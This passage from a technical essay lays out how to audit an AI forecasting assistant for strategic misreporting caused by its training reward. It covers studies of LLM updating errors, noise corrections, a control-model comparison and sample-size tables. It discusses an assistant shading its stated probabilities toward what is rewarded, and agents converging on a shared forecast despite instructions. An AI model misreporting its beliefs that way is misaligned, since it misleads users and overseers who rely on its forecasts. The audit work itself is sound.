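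By contrast, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that five newer models all overreacted to the results of chemistry and biology experiments they had chosen. They overreacted most after the first batch.

Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in both the slope and movement tests. If a measured belief is too high by chance, the next measurement will probably be lower, so random noise makes a rational forecaster look as if it overreacts. When they added noise to the beliefs of a simulated rational agent, the slope was −0.035 instead of zero. It returned almost to zero when they used the previous measurement to stand in for the current one. Noise pushes the slope down, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

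Noise has an even larger effect on total movement, because it adds twice its variance at every revision. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, two reports by the same locally run model on the same prompt differed by 8 to 10 points on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 8 points. Over ten revisions, noise of that size would add about 0.13 to an expected total of 0.25. The developer should reduce it because readers would see the pointless revisions, but those revisions aren't attempts to mislead.

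Models seem to react too little when the new evidence is a news story. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* paired Metaculus questions with headlines to make 1,613 cases, then compared changes in six small models' forecasts with changes in the crowd's. When the models gave a confidence score, they matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in 22% to 35% of cases, and their changes were usually too small. When three of the models had to output only "up", "down" or "still", the best one matched the crowd 49% of the time. The two larger models did worse when given every headline since the question opened instead of only the latest.

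The test's design probably makes the models look less responsive than they were. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of three percentage points, but the scoring counted any change by the crowd as a movement. The crowd had also seen all the news since the question opened, while the main test gave a model only one headline. A second measure, based on the probabilities of the words in a model's answer, gave similar results but also has problems. The models had at most eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's best systems.

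FutureSim tested much stronger models and also found that they revised poorly. GPT-5.5 picked the right answer for 24.8% of questions when it updated its forecasts as the news came in, and for 31.2% when it started afresh the day before each question resolved. Goel and colleagues also gave several agents the same bad set of starting forecasts. The agents improved on them, but none scored as well as it would have by making no forecasts, even though they could see that their forecasts were scoring badly. Some agents treated their own earlier notes as established fact. This anchoring produces the same slow revisions as deliberately releasing news in instalments.

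In another FutureSim experiment, three copies of DeepSeek V3.2 could see the average of their forecasts. Their forecasts converged, even though the researchers had told them the scoring would reward distinct and informative predictions. An auditor who saw only the forecasts might have concluded that the agents were protecting their reputations.

### Comparing the assistant with a control model

A control model can help separate these errors from the effects of the reward. The developer trains the same base model on the same questions for the same number of steps, but rewards it only for the log score of its published number, crediting each date separately. The auditor then runs every test on both models. If both move 20% too much, the audience reward probably isn't the cause. If the control moves 5% too much and the assistant 30%, the difference needs an explanation.

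The reward could still have made the assistant worse at forecasting without making it strategic, for example by adding noise to training. The direction of the difference from the control helps distinguish strategy from noise, because noise alone wouldn't shift forecasts in whichever direction the developer rewards. A strategic assistant rewarded for higher probabilities should give higher forecasts than the control, and a third model rewarded for lower probabilities should give lower ones.

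The number of resolved questions needed depends mostly on the size of the misreport. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap g between the stated probability and the true one, p, at the usual 5% level, an auditor needs about

7.85 p(1 − p)/g²

independent questions. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number. The table uses a true chance of 60% and assumes that the misreport is the same on every question. The last column shows how many pairs of forecasts the auditor needs when comparing the assistant with the control on identical evidence, or comparing two descriptions of the audience. It assumes that single reports vary by 8 points, as in *Hearsay or Fact?*

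| Size of misreport | Resolved questions | Pairs of forecasts on identical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 | 10 |
| 5 points | 750 | 40 |
| 2.5 points | 3,000 | 160 |
| 1 point | 19,000 | 1,000 |

With 330 yes-or-no questions, the number in FutureSim, an auditor could reliably detect a misreport of about eight points. A reaction reward with a weight of 0.1 can add at most 2.5 points to a misreport, so detecting its effect from outcomes would take about ten times as many questions. Comparing pairs of forecasts takes far fewer questions because chance in the outcomes doesn't affect the comparison. But the comparison shows only that two forecasts differ, and the auditor still needs outcomes to learn which is closer to the truth.

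Holding the evidence fixed matters because an agent that does its own searching may find different articles on each run. Five runs of the agent on the WorldAtlas question gave probabilities with a standard deviation of 20 points. With that much variation, detecting a 2.5-point difference would take about 1,000 pairs instead of 160.

For the movement test's statistics to work, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 across all questions, which takes about 12 questions that start at 50% or 34 that start at 10%. Detecting a moderate error takes far more data. They simulated forecasters who received up to 100 signals per question and overweighted each one by 20% in log-odds. With 100 questions, the movement test detected the error 62% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of correlation between successive revisions.

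Both the assistant and the control need several training runs. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, the worst of three runs with the same log-score reward had roughly twice the calibration error of the best. A developer who trained each model only once could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the audience reward, and testing on more questions wouldn't fix this.
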